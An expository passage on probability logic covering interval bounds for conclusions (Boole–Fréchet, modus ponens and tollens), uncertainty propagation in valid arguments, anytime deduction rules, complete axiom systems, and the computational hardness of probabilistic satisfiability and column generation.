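Suppose a flood (z) has only two possible causes, rain (x) and a burst water main (y). Rain has probability 0.5, and a flood has probability 0.6 when it rains, so rain and a flood occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A burst main has probability 0.4, and a flood has probability 0.5 when a main bursts, so a burst main and a flood occur together with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The premises are then P(x) = 0.5, P(y) = 0.4, P(x and z) = 0.3, P(y and z) = 0.2, and P(z without x or y) = 0.

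The probability of a flood can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. These two models reach the ends:

| Rain (x) | Burst main (y) | Flood (z) | Lowest P(z) | Highest P(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.2 | 0 |
| true | false | true | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| false | true | true | 0 | 0.2 |
| false | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| true | true | false | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | false | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| false | true | false | 0.2 | 0.2 |
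| false | false | false | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both bounds have simple certificates. A flood happens whenever "rain and a flood" does, so P(z) is at least 0.3. Every flood comes with rain, with a burst main or with neither, so P(z) is at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5.

If t is the probability of all three events together, and s is the probability of rain and a burst main without a flood, then t and s determine the probabilities of the other worlds. Both t and s can take any value from 0 to 0.2, independently of each other, so the models of these premises form a square. P(z) is 0.5 − t. If a simplex search for the minimum starts at the corner where t and s are both 0, it moves along one edge to t = 0.2, where P(z) is 0.3, and stops. Since s doesn't affect P(z), many models reach each end of the range.

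With letters in place of the numbers, and still no floods without a cause, the lower end is the larger of P(x and z) and P(y and z). The upper end is the smallest of three expressions:

- P(x and z) + P(y and z)
- 1 − P(x) + P(x and z)
- 1 − P(y) + P(y and z)

For the numbers above, the three expressions equal 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. If we raise P(x) and keep the other premises' probabilities fixed, the upper end stays at 0.5 until P(x) reaches 0.8. Above 0.8, the second expression is the smallest, so the upper end falls as P(x) rises, reaching 0.4 at P(x) = 0.9.

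According to *George Boole and the Development of Probability Theory*, Boole gave these five bounds in a paper of 1854, alongside a quadratic equation for the event's probability. He used the bounds to choose the root that he took to be the true solution. For the numbers above, that root is about 0.41, one of the many values that the premises allow.

Henry Wilbraham objected in the same year that the problem has no single answer. The probability of a flood is 0.3 + 0.2 minus the probability of all three events together, which the premises don't determine. Wilbraham also worked out two equations that Boole's method had tacitly added to the premises, and called one of them "eminently anomalous". Boole replied that the equations followed from the method's general principles, and that nobody had produced a case in which the method gave a wrong answer.

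Hugh MacColl produced one in 1880. The causes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the event has probability 0.6 when the first is present and 0.7 when the second is. MacColl also assumed that the causes are independent, and that the event is more probable when both are present than when only one is. The event's probability must then be between 0.18 and 0.186, but Boole's formula gives about 0.191. Without MacColl's two assumptions, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.2, so Boole's value is consistent with the original premises. The example shows that they don't entail it, since they can also be true when it is wrong.

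### Software for small problems

Any linear programming package can solve a problem of this size once we have listed the worlds. The R package Pinference also writes the equations for the user. Its function inferP, documented in *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, takes a target and a list of premises. For the rain problem, the target is P(b | I), and the premises are P(a | I) == 0.7 and P(a > b | I) == 0.8, where > means "if–then" and I is the background information. The function returns two numbers, labelled min and max, which here should be 0.5 and 0.8, or NA for both if the target is conditional on a contradiction.

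The documentation also applies inferP to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host then opens another door to reveal a goat. With all the usual assumptions as premises, both ends of the range for the probability that the car is behind the remaining door are 2/3. One of those assumptions, which people often leave unstated, is that the host has no preference between the other two doors when the contestant has picked the car. Without it, the range runs from 0.5 to 1, so switching is still never worse than staying.

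## Which ranges can be found by hand with inference rules?

For many common patterns of premises, a formula gives the conclusion's interval, so we often don't need to list worlds or solve a linear program. An inference rule uses such a formula as one step of a derivation to get an interval for one sentence from intervals for others. These proofs are short and readable, but a chain of rules can produce an interval wider than the entailed one.

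### "And" and "or"

The best-known formulas are the Boole–Fréchet bounds, which are implicit in Boole's work and which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived explicitly in 1935. If we know only P(A) and P(B), then:

- max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))
- max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

Suppose rain has probability 0.7 and strong wind has probability 0.6. The probability of both is then between 0.3 and 0.6, and the probability of at least one is between 0.7 and 1.

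"A and B" is true only in worlds where both A and B are true, so it can't be more probable than either. It is false only where A is false or B is false. Those worlds have a total probability of at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which leaves at least 0.3 for "A and B". "A or B" is true exactly where at least one of them is true, so its probability is at least that of either and at most their sum.

We can see that the bounds can't be improved by picturing the total probability as a line of length 1. Rain covers 0.7 of the line and wind covers 0.6, and their overlap is the probability of both. If the wind stretch lies inside the rain stretch, the overlap is 0.6 and together they cover 0.7 of the line. If the stretches start from opposite ends, the overlap is 0.3 and together they cover the whole line.

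If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.42, somewhere in the middle of the range. When the probabilities are small, assuming independence gives a value very close to the lower end. If two safety devices each fail with probability 1 in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 1 in 1,000,000. The "and" bounds allow any probability up to 1 in 1,000, which would be correct if the only cause of failure were a power cut that disabled both devices.

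### Arguments with "if"

Modus ponens is the argument from A and A→B to B, and the rain example gave its bounds. If the premises have probability intervals, with P(A) between x and y and P(A→B) between u and v, then P(B) is between max(0, x + u − 1) and v.

Modus tollens is the argument from A→B and "not B" to "not A". To get its bounds, we split A into "A without B" and "A with B". "A without B" is the only case where the conditional is false, so it has probability 1 − P(A→B). "A with B" can have any probability from 0 to P(B). This gives:

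1 − P(A→B) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − P(A→B) + P(B)

If the conditional has probability 0.9 and a flood has probability 0.1, the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.2. The probability of a dry night is therefore at least 0.8.

The same formula applies to an invalid argument. Inferring A from A→B and B is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the street can flood without rain. If P(B) is 0.8 and P(A→B) is 0.9, then P(A) is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the premises limit the probability of rain but don't make rain probable. P(A) is at least 0.1 because the conditional is false with probability 0.1, which can happen only if it rains. P(A) is at most 0.9 because, with probability 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, the conditional is true and there is no flood, which can happen only if it doesn't rain.

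The argument is less informative when its premises are certain. If P(B) and P(A→B) are both 1, P(A) can be anything from 0 to 1, which is why logicians call it invalid. Another fallacy, denying the antecedent, infers "not B" from A→B and "not A". If P(A) is 0.2 and P(A→B) is 0.9, the modus ponens bounds also put P(B) between 0.1 and 0.9.

### At least k of n sentences

"At least k of these n sentences are true" has two extreme cases: "all of them are true" (k = n) and "at least one is true" (k = 1). For a case in between, if three sentences have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, how probable is it that at least two are true?

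The expected number of true sentences is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. This is at least twice the probability that two or more are true, so that probability is at most 0.7. The two least probable sentences give a tighter bound. If at least two of the three sentences are true, at least one of these two is true, and the probability of that is at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

In general, to find the upper end for "at least k are true", we set aside the r most probable sentences, add up the other probabilities, and divide by k − r. We do this for every r from 0 to k − 1 and take the smallest result, or 1 if they are all larger than 1. For the lower end, we apply the same method to the negations. In the example, "at least two are true" is false when at least two of the three sentences are false. The negations have probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, so at least two sentences are false with probability at most 0.8.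 The interval for "at least two are true" is therefore 0.2 to 0.5.

Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves that these bounds are the best possible by building distributions that reach them. The proof represents each sentence as a layer whose length is its probability, placed over a line of length 1. Where k layers overlap, k sentences are true. Salako starts with any arrangement and changes it in steps that never shorten the part of the line with at least k layers. One such step splits a stack of more than k layers into stacks of exactly k when part of the line is still bare. In the example, the final arrangement has the layers for 0.2 and 0.3 side by side on top of the layer for 0.9.

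Once the probabilities are sorted, computing these bounds takes time proportional to n, whereas the general linear program has 2^n unknowns. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, credit the upper bound to Hailperin and to a 1978 paper by Rüger, so Salako's contribution in 2025 was the constructive proof.

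### How uncertainty adds up in a valid argument

A sentence's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. In 1966 Patrick Suppes proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The proof uses only the "or" bound. The conclusion can be false only in worlds where at least one premise is false, and the total probability of those worlds is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. In the rain example, the premises' uncertainties are 0.3 and 0.2, so the flood's uncertainty is at most 0.5.

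Small uncertainties can therefore add up to a large one if there are many premises. In Kyburg's lottery paradox, the standard example, exactly one of 1,000 tickets wins. For each ticket, the premise "this ticket loses" has probability 0.999, which seems high enough to accept. But the 1,000 premises together entail that every ticket loses, which has probability 0. This is consistent with Suppes's theorem, because 1,000 uncertainties of 0.001 add up to 1. If the premises cover only the first ten tickets, the conclusion that all ten lose has an uncertainty of 0.01, which is again the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

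The sum of the premises' uncertainties is the exact worst case for the conclusion's uncertainty whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. If we drop one premise, the others no longer entail the conclusion, so there is a world where the others are true and the conclusion is false. The dropped premise must be false in that world. We find such a world for each premise and give it a probability equal to that premise's uncertainty. The remaining probability goes to a world where all the premises are true. In this model each premise has the right uncertainty, and the conclusion's uncertainty is their sum. If the uncertainties add up to more than 1, the conclusion's probability can be 0.

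Adams and Levine note in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if each premise has an uncertainty of 1%, the conclusion's guaranteed probability falls to 0 once there are 100 premises, unless some of them are redundant. They also note that the strength of the conclusion doesn't affect its worst-case uncertainty. If the premises are equally uncertain, inferring "A and B" from A and B carries the same worst-case uncertainty as inferring B from A and A→B.

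### Redundant premises

If some premises are redundant, the sum of the premises' uncertainties can be far too high a bound on the conclusion's uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises, p, q, r and s, and the conclusion "p and (q or r)". The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11. But the conclusion follows without s, and leaving s out lowers the sum to 5/11.

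Adams and Levine refined the theorem by weighting each premise. They call a set of premises essential if the remaining premises don't entail the conclusion. An essential set is minimal if no smaller part of it is essential. A premise's weight, called its degree of essentialness, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, each multiplied by the premise's weight.

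| Premise | Uncertainty | Smallest minimal essential set | Degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/11 | p alone | 1 | 1/11 |
| q | 2/11 | q and r | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| r | 2/11 | q and r | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| s | 4/11 | none | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3/11, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 8/11.

The weights work as a certificate of the kind described in the previous section. In any world where the conclusion is false, the true premises don't entail it, so the false premises form an essential set and therefore contain a minimal one. If that minimal set has m members, each has a degree of at least 1/m, so their degrees add up to at least 1. The weighted count of false premises is therefore at least 1 in every world where the conclusion is false, and averaging over the worlds gives the bound.

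In this example, though, we could have reached 3/11 without the refinement, because p and q entail the conclusion by themselves and their uncertainties add up to 3/11. The refined bound can even be worse. If r had an uncertainty of 4/11, the weighted sum would be 4/11, while p and q would still give 3/11. Adams and Levine show that the exact worst case here is p's uncertainty plus the smaller of q's and r's, up to a maximum total of 1.

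The refinement is more useful when the conclusion rests on many premises but doesn't require any particular one. Suppose the premises are A, B and C, each with uncertainty 0.1, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are true. Any two premises entail this, which gives a bound of 0.2. Every minimal essential set also has two members, so each premise has degree 1/2 and the refined bound is 0.15, which is exact. If errors in the premises were independent, the conclusion's uncertainty would be only 0.028.

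Adams and Levine apply the same idea to a telephone survey. Suppose 1,000 people each say they are Democrats, and each report has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats could have probability 0, since the uncertainties add up to 20. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, because it is false only if at least 100 reports are false, and the expected number of false reports is at most 20. So some of our confidence in such conclusions comes from deduction alone, although most people would expect an uncertainty far below 0.2.

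They call some arguments "deceptively deductive" because they are valid but get most of their force from an unstated assumption of independence. In one example, we compare ten items in all 45 possible pairs and find each pair equal, with an uncertainty of 0.1 per comparison. The conclusion that all ten are equal can have an uncertainty of 0.5. But if the comparisons' errors are independent and every pattern of equalities is equally probable beforehand, the uncertainty is at most 0.02, even when each comparison is right only two-thirds of the time.

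### What a chain of rules can lose

Every rule so far is correct, and its formula is the best possible if we know only the numbers in its premises. But sentences can also be logically related. If P(A) is 0.5, then P(not A) is also 0.5, and the "and" rule puts the probability of "A and not A" between 0 and 0.5. The true value is 0, since no world makes a contradiction true. The interval is correct because it contains 0, but it is far too wide.

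Haddawy and Frisch used this kind of case in 1987 to show that their first five rules were incomplete. If A and B contradict each other, P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B), but no sequence of those rules yields this. Deriving it requires a rule that takes into account the content of A and B.

A chain can also count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose P(A) is 0.6 and A→B and A→C are both certain. Modus ponens gives P(B) ≥ 0.6 and P(C) ≥ 0.6, and the "and" rule then gives P(B and C) ≥ 0.2. But B and C are both true whenever A is, so P(B and C) ≥ 0.6. The chain subtracts A's uncertainty of 0.4 once for B and again for C.

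### Narrowing an interval step by step

Every correctly derived interval contains all the possible values, so the overlap of any two does too. Haddawy and Frisch used this fact to build a method of deduction, and Frisch and Haddawy later called it anytime deduction. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 for the target. Whenever a derivation produces another interval for the target, we replace the current interval with the overlap. The current interval never widens and is always correct, so we can stop at any time and use it. An empty overlap would show that the premises have no model.

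Their 1987 example has these premises:

- P((A and B)→C) is between 0.8 and 0.9
- P(A) is between 0.7 and 0.8
- P(B) is between 0.8 and 1
- P(D→C) is between 0.7 and 0.8
- P(D) is between 0.5 and 0.7

The target is C. The first three premises have uncertainties of at most 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so P(C) is at least 0.3. C can't be more probable than the first conditional, so P(C) is at most 0.9. In the same way, the last two premises put P(C) between 0.2 and 0.8. The current interval narrows from [0, 1] to [0.3, 0.9] and then to [0.3, 0.8], which is the entailed interval.

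A harder example from 1992 has six premises and the target "B and C". As printed, it has no model: two of the premises require P(C) to be at least 0.5, and another two require it to be at most 0.4. The premises become consistent if we swap the ranges for B→D and C→D, and the derivation stays the same:

- P(A) is between 0.6 and 1
- P(A→B) is between 0.8 and 0.9
- P(A→C) is between 0.9 and 1
- P(B→D) is between 0.8 and 0.9
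- P(C→D) is between 0.5 and 0.8
- P(D) is between 0 and 0.2

Simple chaining does badly here. Modus ponens puts P(B) between 0.4 and 0.9 and P(C) between 0.5 and 1. The "and" rule then gives [0, 0.9] for the target. (Frisch and Haddawy print [0, 0.8], but their own rules give 0.9.) The better derivation keeps B and C together:

1. A→(B and C) is true exactly when A→B and A→C are both true, so the "and" rule puts its probability between 0.7 and 0.9.
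2. Modus ponens with A puts P(B and C) between 0.3 and 0.9. We could stop here with a correct and useful answer.
3. (B and C)→D is true whenever B→D is, so its probability is at least 0.8.
4. Modus tollens with D puts P(B and C) at no more than 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.
5. The overlap of the intervals from steps 2 and 4 is [0.3, 0.4], which is the entailed interval.

The better derivation raises the lower end because it subtracts A's uncertainty only once. It subtracts 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 from 1, which leaves 0.3. The chain subtracts 0.4 + 0.2 for B and 0.4 + 0.1 for C, a total of 1.1, so its lower bound is 0. The upper end is easier to find, because modus tollens with B→D shows that P(B) is at most 0.4.

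J. R. Quinlan's earlier program INFERNO also narrowed intervals in this way, but it worked on a fixed network of sentences and could not form new ones, such as A→(B and C). Frisch and Haddawy note that it therefore could not carry out this derivation.

### How good are the rules?

Frisch and Haddawy list 32 rules, some for conditional probabilities, and prove that all are sound. They also prove that all but one are "quasi-tight", which means no narrower interval would be correct for every choice of sentences that fits the rule's pattern. The exception is the rule that lets us replace an interval with a wider one.

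A quasi-tight rule can still give a loose interval in a particular case, because quasi-tightness concerns the rule's pattern. For example, if P(A) is between 0.5 and 0.6, applying modus ponens to A and A→A gives an interval of 0.5 to 1 for P(A), which is wider than the one we started with. That interval would be the best possible if the second A were replaced by an unrelated B.

Completeness is a stronger property because it concerns whole derivations. A set of rules is complete for a class of problems if applying the rules repeatedly always reaches the entailed interval. Frisch and Haddawy prove that five rules are complete for what they call type-A problems. In these problems, every conditional is certain and links two atomic sentences, every other premise gives an interval for an atomic sentence, and the target is atomic. The five rules are modus ponens, modus tollens, the starting interval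 from 0 to 1, the overlap rule, and a rule for inconsistent premises. For example, if B→A and A→C are certain, P(B) is 0.2 and P(C) is 0.6, the rules put P(A) between 0.2 and 0.6.

Their proof builds a model in which every atomic sentence has the lowest probability the rules allow. We can picture it as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and making each atomic sentence true if the number is at most its derived lower bound. The probability of each atomic sentence then equals its lower bound. If A→B is certain, modus ponens makes B's lower bound at least as high as A's. B is then true whenever A is, so the conditional holds in every world. A similar model reaches the upper bounds.

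Type-B problems also allow uncertain conditionals, and the target can be a conjunction of atomic sentences. The six-premise example is a Type-B problem. Frisch and Haddawy conjectured, but did not prove, that a set of ten rules is complete for these problems.

The conjecture is false. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.5, and A→B, A→C and B→C each have probability 0.7. Then the probability that A is true and B is false is 0.3, so the probability that both are true is 0.2. The same holds for the other two pairs. Let t be the probability that all three are true. The probability that none is true is 1 − 1.5 + 0.6 − t = 0.1 − t, which can't be negative, so t is at most 0.1.

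The ten rules can't bring the upper end below 0.2. We can show this by assigning a weight of 0.2 to the world where all three sentences are true, 0.3 to each of the three worlds where exactly one is true, and −0.1 to the world where none is. The negative weight means that this assignment isn't a model, but its weights add up to 1, match all the premises and obey all ten rules. The rules require only that no world where at least one sentence is true has a negative weight, and that the worlds where at least one of any two conjunctions is true have a total weight of at most 1. Any interval that the rules derive for "A and B and C" must therefore contain 0.2, the value of that conjunction under this assignment.

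### A complete set of axioms

There is a complete system for all finite sets of premises, but it has a richer language. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, gave a complete set of axioms for the propositional part of Nilsson's logic. Their statements compare weighted sums of probabilities with numbers, as in "P(A) − P(B) ≥ 0" or "2P(A) + P(B) ≥ 1", and can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". Four of the axioms are about probability:

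- No probability is negative.
- A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1.
- P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A).
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.

The system also includes ordinary propositional logic and every valid statement about linear inequalities.

These axioms handle the cases that the simpler rules could not. If A and B are the same always-true sentence, the third axiom gives a contradiction probability 0, and by the fourth axiom "A and not A" has probability 0 too. In the three-sentence example, applying the third axiom repeatedly shows that the probability of none being true is 0.1 − t, so t ≤ 0.1 by the first axiom.

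The same approach works in general. The third axiom lets us write any sentence's probability as a sum of the probabilities of single worlds. This gives the same inequalities as the linear program, and the system includes every valid statement about them as an axiom. A proof can therefore require a term for every world. The anytime rules avoid this expansion, but they can give a wider interval than the entailed one.

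Gyenis (2025), in *probabilities are always axiomatizable*, extends the subject beyond classical logic by showing that, for a broad class of logics, an effective procedure can produce a set of axioms for the mixtures of truth assignments. Gyenis also gives a logic for which no finite set of axioms is enough.

### Infinitely many premises

The completeness of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's system covers any finite set of premises, because we can join them into a single statement. No system whose proofs are finite can do the same for every infinite set. Frisch and Haddawy give a simple example, in which there is one premise for each whole number n from 2 up:

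P(A) is between 0.5 − 1/n and 0.5 + 1/n

Together these premises entail that P(A) is exactly 0.5, since any other value lies outside one of the intervals. But a finite proof can use only finitely many of them. If the largest n in the proof is 1,000, a model with P(A) = 0.501 satisfies every premise used, so a sound proof can't conclude that P(A) is 0.5. A logic is compact if whatever follows from an infinite set of premises follows from some finite part of it. This example shows that probability logic, unlike classical propositional logic, isn't compact. An anytime procedure that went through the premises one by one would bring the bounds on P(A) as close to 0.5 as we like, but they would never equal 0.5.

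One remedy is to allow rules with infinitely many premises, such as a rule that infers P(A) = 0.5 from the whole list at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several systems with such rules that are complete even for infinite premise sets. Another remedy is to restrict all probabilities to a fixed finite set of values, such as multiples of 1/100. The premises for n up to 101 would then leave 0.5 as the only possible value.

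Restricting the numbers that statements can mention is not always enough, alone, to make inference rules complete for infinite sets of premises. *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces* proves that this completeness fails in a probability logic for game theory even when the language contains only finitely many numbers.

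## How hard is the calculation, and how large a problem can be solved?

The linear program that finds the ends of the range has one unknown for each possible world. Ten atomic sentences give 1,024 worlds, which a computer can easily handle. But fifty can give about 10^15, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 9,000 terabytes.

The program is smaller when there are few premises, because we can merge worlds that agree on every premise and on the target. Five premises and a target have at most 2^6 = 64 combinations of truth values, however many atomic sentences they mention. But we still have to find out which combinations are consistent, and that can be hard too.

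A problem with a long list of worlds can still be easy if there is a shortcut. For example, the bounds on the probability that at least k of n sentences are true can be found with only sorting and addition. There is probably no such shortcut that works for every set of premises.

### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Nobody knows a fast method for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some world makes every sentence on a list true. But we can quickly check whether a given world does so.

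NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that we can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means it is both NP-hard and in NP. No one knows whether NP-complete problems have fast methods. This is the P versus NP question, and most researchers expect the answer to be no.

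Probabilistic satisfiability (PSAT) is the problem of deciding whether any model gives every sentence in a list its stated probability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, point out that ordinary satisfiability is the special case where every stated probability is 1. PSAT is therefore NP-hard.

A method for solving PSAT would also give us the entailed interval. To find the lower end, we could test whether the premises are consistent with the target's probability being at most 0.5. If they are, we test 0.25 next, and if they aren't, 0.75. Each test halves the range where the lower end can lie, so ten tests locate it to within 0.001.

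Probabilities can make an easy logical problem hard. If every sentence has the form "X or Y", where X and Y are atomic sentences or their negations, a fast method can decide ordinary satisfiability. But Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that PSAT is NP-complete even for such sentences. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points have different colours.

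Each point gets three atomic sentences, "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue", each with probability 1/3. Other premises, each with probability 1, state that no point has two colours and that no two linked points share one. Since a point's three colours exclude each other and their probabilities add up to 1, every world with positive probability gives each point exactly one colour, and since linked points differ, that world is a correct colouring. Conversely, if a correct colouring exists, rotating its colours gives two more, and assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three colourings satisfies all the premises. The sentence "this point is red, green or blue" isn't allowed as a premise because it has three parts, but the three probabilities have the same effect.

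### A model needs only a few worlds

It is less obvious that PSAT belongs to NP, because the natural proof that premises are consistent is a model, and a model for fifty atomic sentences can be a list of about 10^15 probabilities. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if m premises have a model, they also have one with at most m + 1 worlds of positive probability, so the proof can list only those worlds and their probabilities.

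Any probability model for m premises can be reduced to one that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds and keeps each premise's probability the same. Each world has a column of m + 1 numbers, made up of its truth values for the m premises and a 1 for the total. If more than m + 1 worlds have positive probability, their columns are linearly dependent, so we can move probability among these worlds without changing the total or any premise's probability. We keep moving it in the same direction until one world's probability reaches 0, drop that world, and repeat until at most m + 1 are left.

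In the rain example, one model gave the four worlds probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. There are two premises, so three worlds should be enough. Worlds 3 and 4 have the same truth values for both premises, so moving 0.1 from world 3 to world 4 keeps the premises' probabilities the same and leaves only three worlds with nonzero probability.

For twenty premises about fifty atomic sentences, a table of at most 21 worlds and their probabilities is enough to prove consistency. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also show that these probabilities can be fractions short enough to write down. PSAT is therefore in NP, and since it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

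The models that reach the ends of the range can be just as small, so whenever the target can have a particular probability, there is a short proof that it can. Proving that its probability can't be any higher is harder. The weights described earlier are a short certificate, but verifying them means checking an inequality in every world.

Fagin and colleagues proved that satisfiability is also NP-complete for their language, in which statements compare weighted sums of probabilities and can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". In *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues find it surprising that this problem is no harder than satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic.

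Stating that two events are independent requires multiplying probabilities, which probably makes the problem harder. Bläser and colleagues explain that small models still exist, but that their probabilities may take too long to write out. With multiplication, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

### Premises that we know are consistent

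In many applications, we already know that the premises are consistent, for example because their probabilities are frequencies counted in one set of records, which provides a model. Knowing this doesn't make the calculation easier when the target is complicated. Even with no premises, a target's highest possible probability is 1 if some world makes it true and 0 otherwise, so finding that probability solves the satisfiability problem for the target.

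Boole's union problem has a much simpler target, the probability that at least one of n events happens. We are given the probability of each event and of some pairs of them happening together. Boros and Lee (2021), in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, noted that there were signs this problem was hard but no proof. Researchers had proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the given probabilities are consistent, but this left open whether the range of possible values for the target is easy to find when the probabilities are already known to be consistent.

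Kaski and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by proving that finding either end of the range is NP-hard, even when the given probabilities are consistent and concern only single events and pairs of events.

A small example shows how the proof works for the lower end. Suppose five alarms stand in a ring, each sounds with probability 0.2, and neighbours never sound together. These premises are consistent, since exactly one alarm could sound each time, with all five equally likely. At most two alarms can sound together, and the expected number sounding is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the probability that at least one sounds is at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 if each of the five pairs of alarms that aren't neighbours sounds with probability 0.1 and no alarm sounds the rest of the time.

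We can take any network of n points, give each point an event with probability 1/n, and make linked events exclude each other. The lower end is the smallest possible probability that at least one event happens, so we overlap the events as much as we can, using groups with no links inside them. This probability is the network's "fractional chromatic number" divided by n. The fractional chromatic number is the number of colours the network needs if a point can be, say, half red and half blue. It is 2.5 for the ring of five, but computing it for networks in general is NP-hard.

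Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the upper end is NP-hard by relating the dual program to the problem of finding cliques, which are groups of points that are all linked to each other. In their version of the dual, each link has a weight, and the weights inside a clique of s points can add up to at most s − 1. If every link has weight 2/3, a clique of three has a total weight of 2, which is allowed. A clique of four has six links and a total weight of 4, which exceeds the limit of 3. These weights are therefore allowed exactly when the network has no clique of four or more points, and other weights test for cliques of other sizes. A fast method for finding the upper end would give a fast way to check whether weights are allowed, and so to detect cliques, which is NP-hard.

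The union problem is easy at two extremes. If we know only the probabilities of the single events, the "or" bounds from the previous section give the range. If we know the probability of every combination of events happening together, the inclusion–exclusion formula gives the exact answer. It adds the probabilities of the single events, subtracts those of the pairs, adds those of the triples, and so on. But n events have 2^n − 1 such combinations, so the input is about as long as the list of worlds.

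### Adding worlds only when they help

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a method can still work well on many large problems. The standard one is column generation, which uses the fact that a few worlds are always enough. To find the lower end, it works as follows:

1. Start with a few worlds that are enough for a model of the premises.
2. Solve the linear program for these worlds only. The solution also gives a weight for each premise and a constant.
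3. Search all the possible worlds for one where the weighted sum of the premises, plus the constant, exceeds the target.
4. If there is such a world, add it and return to step 2. If there is none, the weights are a valid certificate, so the current value is the lower end.

In the rain example, we could start with worlds 1, 2 and 3. The only model that uses just these worlds gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so P(B) is 0.8. The weights are 0 for A and 1 for A→B, with a constant of 0, because A→B and B have the same truth values in these three worlds. In world 4, A→B is true but B is false, so the weighted sum exceeds the target by 1.

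We therefore add world 4 and solve again. The smallest P(B) is now 0.5, and the weighted sum is A + (A→B) − 1. This sum doesn't exceed B in any world, so we stop with 0.5 as the lower end. We find the upper end by applying the same method to "not B".

We could have checked all four worlds in the example, but in a large problem the search has to find a suitable world without listing the others. Hansen and colleagues do this by translating logic into arithmetic. They write each atomic sentence as a variable that is 0 or 1, "not x" as 1 − x, "x and y" as xy, and "x or y" as x + y − xy. In the first round of the example, the target minus the weighted sum is then −(1 − a)(1 − b), where a stands for rain and b for a flood. Its smallest value is −1, which occurs when a and b are both 0. This is world 4, a dry night without a flood.

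Minimising such an expression is NP-hard in general, so column generation moves the difficulty into the search. In most rounds, though, any world that improves the solution will do, and a quick search that offers no guarantees can often find one. An exact search is necessary only when the quick search fails, to prove that no such world is left. Hansen and colleagues report that this final search usually takes little time, because most of the weights are 0 by then, which leaves few terms in the expression.

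Stopping column generation early can give an interval that is too narrow, rather than too wide as with the anytime method, because it has used only some of the worlds. If an exact search shows that the weighted sum exceeds the target by at most d in any world, subtracting d from the constant makes the weights valid, so the current value minus d is a correct lower bound. After the first round of the rain example, this bound is only 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, but it reaches the true lower end of the interval when d falls to 0.

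Georgakopoulos and colleagues use a related method to show that PSAT can be solved quickly for any class of sentences for which the search is fast. They solve the dual program with the ellipsoid algorithm, whose number of rounds grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of premises.

### Solved sizes and hard cases

According to Hansen and colleagues, researchers reported in 1991 solving problems with 200 sentences, 20 of them conditional, in about 30 minutes on a workstation. By 1999, column generation could handle up to 500 unconditional sentences, and more when researchers split a problem into parts. Problems with 100 atomic sentences, 200 sentences and 200 comparisons between their probabilities took about 1,000 seconds.

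Computers, linear programming packages and satisfiability solvers are all much faster than in the 1990s, so the figure of several hundred sentences is better read as a lower bound on what is feasible today. The number of sentences is also a poor guide to difficulty, since problems of the same size can take very different amounts of time.

The difficulty of a random satisfiability problem depends partly on the ratio of sentences to atomic sentences. Suppose each sentence joins three randomly chosen atomic sentences or their negations with "or". When the ratio is low, nearly every list of sentences is satisfiable, and a solver quickly finds a suitable world. When the ratio is high, nearly every list is contradictory, and the contradiction is usually easier to find than at ratios in between. The shift from satisfiable to contradictory happens abruptly at about 4.3 sentences for each atomic sentence,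 and the hardest problems cluster around that point. Researchers call this shift a phase transition.

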